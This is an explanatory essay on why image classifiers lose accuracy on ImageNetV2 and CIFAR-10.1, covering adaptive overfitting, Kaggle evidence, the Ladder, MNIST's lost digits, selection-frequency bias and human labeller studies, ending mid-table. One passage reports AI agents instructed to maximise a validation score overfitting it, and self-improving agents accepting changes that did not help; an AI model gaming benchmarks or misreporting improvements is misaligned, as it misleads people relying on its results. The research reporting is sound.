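All three sets could accurately be described as ten Flickr photographs per class from the years just after ImageNet, which a large majority of crowd workers confirmed on average and the researchers then checked by hand. Even MatchedFrequency has an average selection frequency above 0.7. A reader with only this description could not tell whether PNASNet would score 72% or 84%. TensorFlow's *imagenet v2* page, in a catalogue from which programmers download datasets, lists the three sets as settings of one dataset, with the same thousand classes and the same paper to cite. MatchedFrequency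 is the default.

The organisers of the original ImageNet also had to decide how many votes were enough, and a somewhat stricter or looser rule would have produced an equally valid validation set with different scores. PNASNet's 82.9% therefore depends partly on the network and partly on unpublished thresholds. Recht and colleagues point out that a test set could be harder still. On MatchedFrequency images with selection frequencies between 0.4 and 0.6, models score about 20 points lower than on the whole set and about 30 points lower than on the original validation set. A test set with many more such images could still come from Flickr, have correct labels and be approved by more than half the workers on average.

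This makes a change in the filtering a plausible cause of the drop. Accuracy is 11.8 points lower on MatchedFrequency than on the old validation set, but changing only the sampling rule can shift accuracy by more than that within a single pool of candidate images. A drop of this size therefore does not prove that the models had adapted to the old images, and Recht and colleagues still consider a difference between the data distributions the leading explanation.

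Selection frequency, at least as measured, cannot fully explain that difference. All three new sets have a higher average selection frequency than the original's 0.71, so if it alone determined how hard an image is, models should do better on all three. They do better only on TopImages. Threshold0.7 averages 0.85, and models still lose 3.2 points on it.

In the original validation set, too, models do worse on images that fewer workers ticked, by about 10 to 15 points for those ticked by 40 to 60% of workers. But when Recht and colleagues binned images by the share of workers who ticked them, models scored lower on the new images than on the old ones in every bin, by about 20 points in the middle bins and 5 to 10 in the lowest and highest.

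Either the new images are harder in some way that workers' votes do not capture, or the votes are too rough a measure. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues for the second explanation, saying that noise in the votes left ImageNetV2 with lower true selection frequencies than the original. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that correcting for this shrinks the unexplained part of the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

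The models' rankings change much less between test sets than their scores do. The same four networks lead on the original validation set and on all three new ones, and no model moves by more than seven places on any of them. Two networks will usually rank in the same order on all four sets unless they are very close, but estimates of how often a network will be right on new photographs from Flickr differ by more than ten points depending on the set used.

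## Did years of tuning to the old test sets cause the drop?

Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the old CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues collected new ones. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. Researchers will also have tried many models that they never published.

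Choosing models by their test scores favours lucky models as well as good ones. Suppose a researcher trains 100 versions of a network that all have a true accuracy of 93% and make unrelated mistakes. On 10,000 test images, their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.26 points, so the best of the 100 will typically score about 93.6%. If the researcher publishes that version and its score, the extra 0.6 points are adaptive overfitting. Other researchers may then start from the published version and repeat the process.

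In theory, tuning to a test set can inflate scores much more. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares two cases. If someone fixes k models before seeing any scores on n test images, the largest error among the scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If someone instead combines models according to their earlier scores, they can inflate the result by as much as √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 images, ignoring constant factors, these are about 2 points and 10 points. Ten points would be enough to explain most of the drops on CIFAR-10.1.

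### Three parts of the drop

Let A_S be a model's accuracy on the old test set and A_D its accuracy over the whole distribution behind that set, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its distribution. Then

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′).

Recht and colleagues write the same identity with error rates, which reverses the signs. They call A_S − A_D the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old score overstates the model's accuracy on fresh images from the old distribution. The distribution gap, A_D − A_D′, is the accuracy the model loses because the new images come from a harder distribution. The last term is sampling error in the new score, which is too small to explain the drops.

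One model's scores are not enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. The 110-layer ResNet scored 93.5% on the old test set and 85.2% on the new one. Its true accuracy on CIFAR-10's distribution might be about 85%, with tuning having raised the old score. It might equally be 93.5%, with harder new images causing the whole drop, or anything in between.

### Comparing older and newer models

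A series of models gives more information, because the adaptivity gap should grow along the series. Each new network builds on designs and settings that earlier researchers had already selected on the same images. If this selection were the main source of progress, scores on the old test set would keep rising while accuracy on new images levelled off. For any two models, leaving sampling error aside,

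gain on the new set = gain on the old set − growth in the adaptivity gap − growth in the distribution gap.

AlexNet scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet images and PNASNet, several years later, scored 82.9%, a gain of 26.4 points. On the new MatchedFrequency images they scored 44.0% and 72.2%, a gain of 28.2 points. If a quarter of the original gain had come from tuning to the validation images, and the distribution gap had stayed the same, the gain on the new images would have been about 20 points. On CIFAR-10, the best PyramidNet led the AlexNet-style network by 9.9 points on the old pictures and by 18.0 on the new ones. Across all the models, the fitted slopes were 1.11 for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10, so gains on the old test sets tended to come with larger gains on the new ones.

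Recht and colleagues had also expected more overfitting on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 is small enough for almost any research group to run many experiments on it, while ImageNet long required more computing power than many groups had. But the best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, and the best ImageNet model lost 10.7.

The slope is good evidence against a large and growing adaptivity gap, but the two test sets show only the combined growth of the adaptivity and distribution gaps. Harder images may lower a weaker model's accuracy by more points than they lower the accuracy of a model that is right 98% of the time. A shrinking distribution gap could therefore offset some growth in the adaptivity gap. Correcting how the researchers matched the new ImageNet images to the old ones also changes the slope, as the next section explains.

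Recht and colleagues point out another possibility that their data cannot exclude. Any amount of tuning to a test set might lead to roughly the same drop in accuracy. This could happen if most of the overfitting came from early choices that every later network inherited. All models would then lose the same number of points, later ones would still be better, and the slope would look just as it does. They suggest that testing for this would require new test data drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old.

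### Test data that nobody had tuned to

Such data did exist for an older benchmark, MNIST, which dates from 1994 and consists of small images of handwritten digits. Its creators made 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 later went missing. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the original source, a large collection of handwriting from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

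Two surviving paragraphs describe how MNIST's creators chose and processed the digits. Yadav and Bottou followed this description and, using only the training digits, adjusted their image processing until their results closely matched the originals. Apart from 147 images that were off by one pixel, no pixel differed from the original by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. As a check, they trained a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, on MNIST. It misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the reconstructed versions, so reconstructing the digits hardly affects the score.

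The table gives error rates in percent for seven models trained on MNIST. The first three use methods other than convolutional networks.

| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Lost 50,000 digits | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Simple network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
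| ResNet, 18 layers | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| VGG, 11 layers | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Three combined networks | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Every model did slightly worse on the lost MNIST digits than on the official ones, which researchers had used for 25 years. MNIST error rates are so low that we would expect only a small rise in points, so it helps to compare the rises with the chance variation that tuning exploits. The largest rise, 0.41 points, is a little over three standard deviations of a score on 10,000 digits. An effect of similar size in standard deviations would be about 0.8 points for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, which lost 8.3, and about 0.6 points for PNASNet on ImageNet, which lost 10.7. The conversion is rough, but these effects are far too small to explain either drop.

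Even the small rise on MNIST may not all come from tuning. Yadav and Bottou traced the digits to their writers and found that the official 10,000 test digits were not a random sample of the 60,000. Nearly half of the 10,000 come from only 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose digits are very clean. If those 48 wrote more neatly than the other employees in the collection, the official test digits would have been slightly easier from the start.

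The models' order survived better than their exact scores. The best model stayed the best, and the only swap in the table is between the VGG and the ResNet, which are too close to separate. Yadav and Bottou explain this by pairing. When two models take the same test, the digits that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, and only the digits on which they differ matter. If one model alone fails on a digits and the other alone fails on b, the first is worse with 95% confidence when

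a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b).

In their example, one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with a = 40 and b = 10. The difference of 30 is well above the required 12, and the conclusion still holds after a standard correction for as many as 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the corrected interval for the first model's error rate runs from 1.5% to 2.5%, which is too wide to tell the two models apart. A test set can therefore remain useful for choosing between models long after its exact scores have become doubtful.

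Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides the same kind of evidence on a larger scale. It usually splits each competition's test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for both parts without knowing which examples are in which, and they see only their public score until the deadline, so they can tune only to the public part. A random split leaves no distribution gap, so any systematic difference between the two scores points to adaptive overfitting.

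*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points of zero and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, and all five had some other fault. One was not split truly at random, three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples, and one took its roughly 4,000 examples from just seven people.

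The researchers also looked at the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most adapted to the public part. In an insurance competition with 24,532 submissions, the best public scores overstated the private ones by about one point. In a speech recognition competition of similar size, the private scores were higher. In most of the biggest competitions, the public and private scores differed by more than chance would produce, and the top submissions deviated most, which suggests some mild overfitting. With a hundred thousand or more test examples, however, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, and both the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set are large enough.

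Kaggle competitions end at a deadline, whereas researchers used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, so we can't infer the effects of a decade of reuse from the competitions alone. MNIST provides better evidence of those effects.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested this more directly by deliberately tuning on the test set, which textbooks forbid. For CIFAR-10, they used eight network designs and did 30 runs with each. In each run, they re-split the pooled 60,000 images, trained the design with 30 random combinations of settings, and picked the best combination twice, once by accuracy on a separate validation set and once by accuracy on the test set. Together with the study's other four tasks, this came to 36,000 trained models.

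Picking settings by test-set accuracy raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy by an average of only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the design, and did not change the ranking of the designs. In 48% of runs the two selection methods gave the same test accuracy, almost always because both led to the same settings. On CIFAR-10.1, the advantage of the models picked by the test set was too small to distinguish from noise.

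The gain was nearly the same for all eight designs, so it looks like the constant penalty that the slope argument cannot rule out. But it is tiny compared with the 8 points that typical networks lost on CIFAR-10.1. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that one random search is much milder than years of tuning by thousands of people, and they did not measure how such gains add up when researchers build on each other's selected models. The MNIST results do include that accumulation, and they also suggest an effect of less than one point. Most of the drop must therefore come from the distribution gap.

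### Why reuse did so little harm

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) suggests one reason. It proposes an algorithm for competition leaderboards that releases a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point. If a submission's error rate is more than one step below the previous best, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. If the best so far is 7%, the leaderboard shows 7% for a submission with 6.6% errors and 6% for one with 5.8%. Competitors never see small fluctuations, so they cannot learn from them.

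Blum and Hardt's proof bounds how much a competitor can learn from the leaderboard. With a step of one point, the best error rate can improve only about 100 times, so a list of those improvements, with the round and new score for each, contains everything the leaderboard has revealed. There are relatively few such lists, and so relatively few models that the competitor could have been led to submit. The usual bound for models fixed in advance can then cover all of them at once.

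The resulting bound on the Ladder's error grows with the number of submissions k as (log k)^(1/3), compared with √k for an ordinary leaderboard. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary bound by ten and the Ladder's by only about 1.3. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard, Kaggle's method quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values.

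No one ran the Ladder on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers behave somewhat as if they were using it, because they mostly build on clear improvements over the best published result and ignore small ones. This explanation is plausible, though Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour it over the alternative that the models people try are too similar to overfit.

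The study by Mania and colleagues supports that alternative. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both models were right or both were wrong about an image. If mistakes were unrelated, this would happen on a fraction e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) of images for two models with error rates e₁ and e₂. That fraction averages 0.62 over all the pairs, but the actual average was 0.85. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so nearly a third of the validation set made no difference to any comparison between them.

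Reusing a test set does less harm when the models tested on it are similar. If a new network gets almost the same images right and wrong as an old one, its score will be about as inflated or deflated as the old one's, so testing it adds little chance of a fluke. By the standard calculation, researchers could test 257,397 models on the 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. For networks from an automated search on CIFAR-10, which agreed on 97.5% of images, the increase was about tenfold.

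These counts are based on the assumption that researchers don't look at the scores before choosing the next model, but in practice they do. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity also helps in that case, but the size of the benefit depends on the similarity among all the models researchers might have tried, which is much harder to measure.

Having many classes may also limit overfitting. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that the worst possible inflation in accuracy is smaller when a task has many classes. For 1,000 adaptively chosen models on 50,000 images, it falls from about 14 points with two classes to about 2 with ImageNet's thousand, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

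A more recent explanation for why tuning causes little overfitting is that successful recipes contain little information. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while repeatedly checking a validation set. Another agent compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation set, followed the prompt and largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can specify a network design and a few settings, but hardly any of the quirks of thousands of particular images.

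In a separate experiment, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, a stricter form of the Ladder. They did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. To check that their method could detect overfitting, the researchers also gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. These gaps disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt.

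### Benchmarks with more than one score

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly rank models by a single number, and the Ladder explanation depends on that. Many language model benchmarks report separate scores for several tasks, so a model can be the best in many ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can remove the protection against overfitting. If the number of scores is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of scores reaches a multiple of that logarithm, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as it does for unrestricted adaptive use.

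Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. Each submission was a random rule for deciding which of two language models should answer each question, and a final rule combined them by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had dominated it across the tasks. The gap between the best score on the reused questions and the best on held-out questions then had a 90th percentile of 8.4 points, averaged over the benchmarks, compared with 4.1 when the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. It may arise in practice with AI agents that improve themselves by repeatedly checking a fixed benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026)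 cites several recent studies in which such agents often accepted changes that did not really help.

Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the Kaggle study and the research on model similarity, has since written a book about why benchmarks worked at all, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (online 2025, print 2026). In an essay of the same name, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke the statistical rules for test sets and made progress anyway. His explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, apart from its size. The main ImageNet-era model designs, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

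Hardt does not expect this stability to last for language models. Developers train them on huge collections of web text, so a high score may partly reflect practice on similar questions. Combining many tasks into one ranking also makes the order less stable, and adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change which of the top models ranks first. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he now considers AI benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

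## How much of the ImageNetV2 drop comes from noise in the matching of images?

Tuning to the old test sets seems to account for less than a point of lost accuracy, so most of the drop on ImageNetV2 must come from a difference between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues had tried to remove the most likely difference by matching selection frequencies, so that crowd workers would find the two sets equally easy to recognise. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue that the matching erred in a predictable direction. They estimate that this error accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points that networks lose on average, and that 3.6 ± 1.5 points remain unexplained.

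The problem lies in treating about ten votes per image as an exact measurement.

### Why noise that averages out still spoils the match

An image's true selection frequency is the fraction of all crowd workers who would select it if they all saw it. Votes from ten workers can only estimate this fraction. The errors in these estimates average out to zero over a large collection of images, but not over images chosen because of their votes.

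Suppose every image has a true selection frequency of either 0.6 or 0.8. An image with a frequency of 0.6 gets exactly seven ticks from ten workers 21.5% of the time, and an image with a frequency of 0.8 does so 20.1% of the time. Seven ticks therefore barely help to tell the two kinds apart, and the best guess depends on where the image came from. If four in five raw Flickr candidates are of the 0.6 kind, the candidates with seven ticks have a true average of 0.64. If four in five ImageNet images are of the 0.8 kind, because the original organisers had already removed most of the poor ones, the ImageNet images with seven ticks have a true average of 0.76. Someone who matches images by their ticks will pair these two groups and wrongly assume that their true selection frequencies are equal.

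Engstrom and colleagues compare the situation to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These ten flips can't distinguish the kept coins from the rigged ones, but another ten would, since about half would land tails.

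The ImageNetV2 team was in the same position. The two sets seemed to match closely, but the team had calculated the new set's average selection frequency from the same votes it had used to choose the images.

The bias would also explain why models did worse on the new images in every selection frequency bin, because the new images in each bin would actually be less recognisable than the old ones in the same bin.

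Engstrom and colleagues also considered whether the bins were too wide. In the lowest bin, for instance, the ImageNet images might cluster around 0.15 and the Flickr images around 0.10. They judged this effect minor, at least on average, because the observed frequencies of the two finished sets agree closely.

### A formula for the bias

Engstrom and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the procedure to see how the error depends on the number of workers. They used Beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), so a larger a moves the mean towards 1. They assumed that the true selection frequencies of raw Flickr images follow Beta(a, b) and those of ImageNet images follow Beta(a + 1, b). Showing each Flickr image to one worker and keeping the images that worker selects would turn the first distribution into the second.

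The simplified replication then has two steps:

1. Show each Flickr image to n workers and count its ticks, k.
2. Keep the image with a probability proportional to the share of ImageNet images that get k ticks, divided by the share of Flickr images that get k ticks.

With exact measurements, the second step would keep each image with a probability proportional to its true selection frequency s, and the new set would follow the ImageNet curve. With n workers, the ratio in the second step turns out to be proportional to k + a. An image gets ns ticks on average, so its chance of being kept is proportional to ns + a. The extra a is the source of the bias, because it gives a chance even to images that no worker would ever tick. Working through the algebra, Engstrom and colleagues find that the selection frequencies of the new set follow a mixture:

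new set = n/(n + a + b) × ImageNet curve + (a + b)/(n + a + b) × raw Flickr curve.

If a = b = 2, raw Flickr images have a mean selection frequency of 0.5, and the target for the new set is 0.6. With ten workers, the weight on the ImageNet curve is 10/14, or 71%. The other 29% of the new set is distributed like unfiltered Flickr images, so the mean is about 0.571. An image that nobody would select is one sixth as likely to be included as one that everybody would select, when it should have no chance. With 40 workers, the mean rises to about 0.591. It takes 36 workers to get within 0.01 of the target and 396 to get within 0.001.

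The bias always makes the new set more like the pool it came from. If the Flickr candidates had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet, the two curves in the mixture would be identical and noisy votes would cause no bias. The real candidates had much lower selection frequencies than ImageNet on average, as expected of unfiltered search results. Engstrom and colleagues use the Beta curves only as an illustration, so the numbers above do not estimate the bias in ImageNetV2.

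### Voting again with forty workers

The coin analogy suggests testing for noise by collecting fresh votes on images that the team had already chosen. Engstrom and colleagues did this for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the old validation set, reusing the original task and most of its code. Forty workers judged each grid of 48 images, which contained ten old images, ten new ones, 22 from Flickr and six controls from other classes.

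| Votes | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Original, about ten workers per image | 71% | 73% |
| Repeated, 40 workers per image | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The new images went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Sampling error in the repeated averages is only about 0.1 points.

Both averages also rose by a lot, so the later workers must have voted differently from the earlier ones. Engstrom and colleagues paid at least twice the original rate per grid, shuffled the images for each worker, and stopped people from voting on the same image more than once. Repeat voting had affected 5.6% of the original votes. They think the most important change was to admit only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks. In a study they cite, 16.4% of unscreened Mechanical Turk workers reported having had a fatal heart attack, compared with 0.4% of screened ones.

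The new conditions probably did not create the gap, because the workers could not tell old images from new, so any change in their care or generosity should have affected both. Careless voting also tends to shrink a difference. If half the workers ticked nothing, a true gap of 4.5 points would look like one of 2.25, but it would not become a two-point lead for the wrong side, as it can when images are chosen by their votes. Excluding the least careful workers only moved the gap from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

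Engstrom and colleagues then ran three experiments on the original votes, so that the new conditions could not affect the results.

They first repeated the matching with fewer votes per image to add noise. The accuracy gap between the old images and the matched set grew from about 12 points with ten votes to 14 with five. The gap was still shrinking as the number of votes reached ten, so more votes would presumably have narrowed it further.

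They then split the votes, using five to choose images and the rest to check them. The chosen images averaged 0.71, exactly the target, on the five votes used to select them, and 0.69 on the remaining votes.

In the third experiment, they removed every Flickr candidate that fewer than two of four reserved workers had ticked, then matched images from this cleaner pool using the votes of five other workers. They matched images from the full pool in the same way. The two sets had almost the same selection frequency on the votes used for matching, but models scored about 3 points higher on the set from the cleaner pool. This experiment is the most convincing of the three, because a procedure that really equalised selection frequency would give the same accuracy from either pool.

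The original votes therefore confirm that the bias exists, but ten votes per image are too few to determine its size, so the estimate of 3.6 points depends on the newer votes. The two-point shortfall in the second experiment is less than half the gap found with the repeated votes, even though matching on five votes should be more biased than matching on ten. Engstrom and colleagues reply that careless workers shrink differences between averages, and that an average is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. They also point out that extra votes narrow the accuracy gap about twice as fast in the original data as in their own. That comparison is loose, because one calculation starts from the raw Flickr pool and the other from the finished ImageNetV2.

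### From votes to accuracy

A gap of 4.5 points in selection frequency does not translate directly into points of accuracy. To make the conversion, Engstrom and colleagues ask how a model would do on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Call this adjusted accuracy A_adj, and let A_old and A_new be the ordinary accuracies. Leaving aside a small sampling error,

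A_old − A_new = (A_old − A_adj) + (A_adj − A_new).

The second bracket is the part of the drop that selection frequency can account for. The first is the rest, which may reflect adaptive overfitting as well as any other difference between the images.

The adjustment reweights the new images to match the old mix of clear and unclear ones. For example, a model might get 80% of clear images right and 40% of unclear ones. If 70% of the new images are clear, compared with 85% of the old ones, its accuracy on the new set is 68%. Giving the clear images a total weight of 85% raises that to 74%, so 6 points of the drop would come from the mix of images.

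Engstrom and colleagues did this for more than a hundred published networks, using 41 groups instead of two, one for each possible number of ticks from 0 to 40. This simple version leaves a drop of 5.7 points. That figure must still be too large, because the method still matches images on noisy votes, though from 40 workers instead of ten. They corrected for the remaining noise in two ways.

The first is the jackknife, a standard method for reducing the bias of an estimate. Suppose that the bias with n workers is c/n for some unknown c. Leaving out one worker changes the bias to c/(n − 1), so the estimate moves by

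c/(n − 1) − c/n = c/(n(n − 1)).

Multiplying this change by n − 1 gives the whole bias, c/n, which one can then subtract. Engstrom and colleagues left out each vote in turn and averaged the results. The jackknife cut the drop to 4.6 points. They think this correction is still somewhat too small, because the bias does not shrink exactly as 1/n.

For the other correction, they modelled the true selection frequencies directly. They described each set of images by a blend of three Beta distributions, and chose the blend that made the observed numbers of ticks most likely, given the randomness of 40 votes. They then fitted a smooth curve g(s) for a model's accuracy on new images with true selection frequency s. Averaging that curve over the old images gives the adjusted accuracy:

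A_adj = ∫ g(s) p_old(s) ds,

where p_old(s) is the fitted distribution for the old images. This leaves the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues report as their main result.

| Correction for selection frequency | Drop that remains, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweighting with 5 votes per image | 8.5 |
| Reweighting with 10 votes | 7.3 |
| Reweighting with 40 votes | 5.7 |
| Reweighting with 40 votes, plus the jackknife | 4.6 |
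| Fitted curves for true selection frequency | 3.6 |

Counting votes and reweighting account for 6 of the 8.1 points of correction. The other 2.1 depend on an extrapolation from 40 workers to infinitely many. Without that extrapolation, the corrected drop is 5.7 points, less than half of the original drop.

### A slope close to one

The correction also weakens an argument from the previous section. Among the networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.13 ± 0.05 extra points on the new ones, close to the 1.11 in the original study. The correction lowers this figure to 1.01 ± 0.09.

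On the uncorrected line, a network with 65% accuracy on the old images loses 2.6 points more than one with 85%. On the corrected line, it loses 0.2 points more. Better networks therefore had an apparent advantage on ImageNetV2 mostly because they were better at recognising the extra hard images that the matching had let in.

A slope of about 1 still means that the later networks' gains on the old images carry over in full to the new ones, but the margin of error now includes slopes as low as 0.92. At that slope, PNASNet's 26.4-point lead over AlexNet on the old images would shrink to 24.3 points on the new ones, so about 2 points of progress could be an effect of tuning. The evidence from MNIST and from deliberate tuning experiments, which does not depend on selection frequencies, suggests a smaller effect.

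### How firm is the 3.6?

The stated margin of 1.5 points roughly indicates the statistical uncertainty. Engstrom and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their corrected accuracies by resampling the images, but these intervals exclude the error from choosing the wrong kind of curve. To check for that error, they repeated the analysis with fewer workers and with more than four times as many adjustable parameters, and got similar results. The jackknife gives some further support, since it makes different assumptions and its estimate differs by one point.

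Both methods assume that votes are independent and that the chance of a worker ticking an image depends only on the image. In practice, some workers tick more readily than others, whatever the image shows. Engstrom and colleagues did not model these differences. They expect that doing so would reveal more bias and shrink the 3.6 points further, which is plausible, but they give no estimate.

A subtler problem is that the old images were judged twice and the new ones only once. Workers judged the old images when the organisers built ImageNet, and different workers judged them again years later for the comparison with ImageNetV2. The two groups may have had somewhat different ideas of what counts as a throne, for example. An old image with a high score has met both groups' standards, but the earlier workers might have rejected a new image with the same score. Old images could therefore be clearer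 than new ones even when the later workers select both equally often, and collecting more votes now would not reveal the difference. This may account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but measuring it would require more information about the original labelling than anyone has published.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), a study of ImageNet's labels, notes that a low new score for an ImageNet image is probably an underestimate, since the image must have scored well before to enter the dataset. It also plots a ResNet-50's accuracy in each class against the class's selection frequency. Accuracy generally rises with selection frequency, but not in every class, so the votes are an imperfect measure of how hard an image is for a model.

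The 8.1 points that selection frequency "explains" after reweighting include the effect of anything correlated with it. If small or half-hidden objects make workers hesitate and also make networks fail, the correction removes their effect without identifying them. The networks did misclassify those images. Engstrom and colleagues showed that ImageNetV2 contains more such images than its makers intended, and how that happened.

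Members of the ImageNetV2 team continued to treat the drop as a weakness of the models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used ImageNetV2 as a leading example of a shift that arises without anyone altering the images. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that subtle effects of the replication process accounted for almost all of the drop, and cited Engstrom and colleagues. This overstates Engstrom and colleagues' estimate, which leaves about 30% of the drop unexplained.

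The team's main evidence is a test of five trained labellers in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). Each labeller's accuracy on the old and new images differed by at most one point, while networks lost 5 to 8 points under the same scoring. Taori and colleagues infer that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap either. After learning of the labeller experiment, the reviewer wrote that it had changed their view of the gap.

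Neither study re-estimates the 3.6 points, and the human results do not contradict the bias. Engstrom and colleagues ask why the new images differ from the old ones, while Shankar and colleagues ask whether the difference should matter to a competent viewer. The participants also worked under very different conditions. A crowd worker looks over 48 pictures for a few cents and may miss a small or partly hidden object. The trained labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each image and could consult a written guide and a hundred training examples of every class.

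## Are the new images harder for people, or wrongly labelled?

Noisy matching let more unclear images into ImageNetV2 than its makers intended. A model may get such an image wrong because the object is hard for anyone to recognise, or its sensible answer may be marked wrong because the label is incorrect or names only one of several objects in the picture. If the images are harder for everyone, careful people should also lose accuracy on them. But faulty labels would lower people's scores too, so the labels have to be corrected before people and models can be compared fairly.

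### Nine students and the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures

Recht and colleagues first examined the CIFAR-10.1 pictures that every model got wrong, and found them all valid and recognisable. Because they had chosen the pictures themselves, they were not neutral judges, so they recruited nine graduate students from three research groups at Berkeley. The students saw only the roughly 5% of each set that the fewest models had classified correctly, which was 500 old pictures and 115 new ones. The pictures appeared in random order, and the students assigned each to one of the ten classes without knowing which set it came from.

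On average, the students scored 77.2% on the old pictures and 78.0% on the new ones. Five of the nine did better on the new pictures and four on the old. With only 115 new pictures, each student's score on them has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Averaging the nine scores doesn't remove the chance effect of which pictures were used, because all the students saw the same ones. Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary.

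The choice of pictures also limits this comparison. A 110-layer ResNet gets 14.8% of the new pictures wrong, but the students saw only 5.7% of that set, so at least 9 of those 14.8 points come from pictures that no student saw. The students could have done equally well on the worst pictures from each set even if CIFAR-10.1 had many more moderately difficult ones.

### Five labellers and 2,000 ImageNet pictures

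The study by Shankar and colleagues is a better test because it corrects the labels first and covers ordinary images as well as hard ones. Their trained labellers' accuracy fell by at most one percentage point on ImageNetV2.

Three of the labellers first made a new set of correct labels. They collected the top predictions of 72 models on 20,000 old validation images and 20,683 images from the three versions of ImageNetV2, and marked each of the 182,597 distinct predictions right or wrong. An image could have several correct labels. After a six-month break, all five labellers practised on other validation images and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. They also consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience, because ImageNet includes 118 dog breeds.

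Each labeller then classified the same 2,000 images over 28 days, with 1,000 from each set shuffled together. The labellers gave some answers that no model had predicted, so the group reviewed these afterwards, mixed with model answers to reduce bias.

The table gives the percentage of images for which each person or model named any valid class. The AdvProp network was trained partly on adversarial examples, and the FixRes network was trained on a billion Instagram pictures before being trained on ImageNet. The drops are calculated from unrounded scores.

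| Labeller or model | Old images | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
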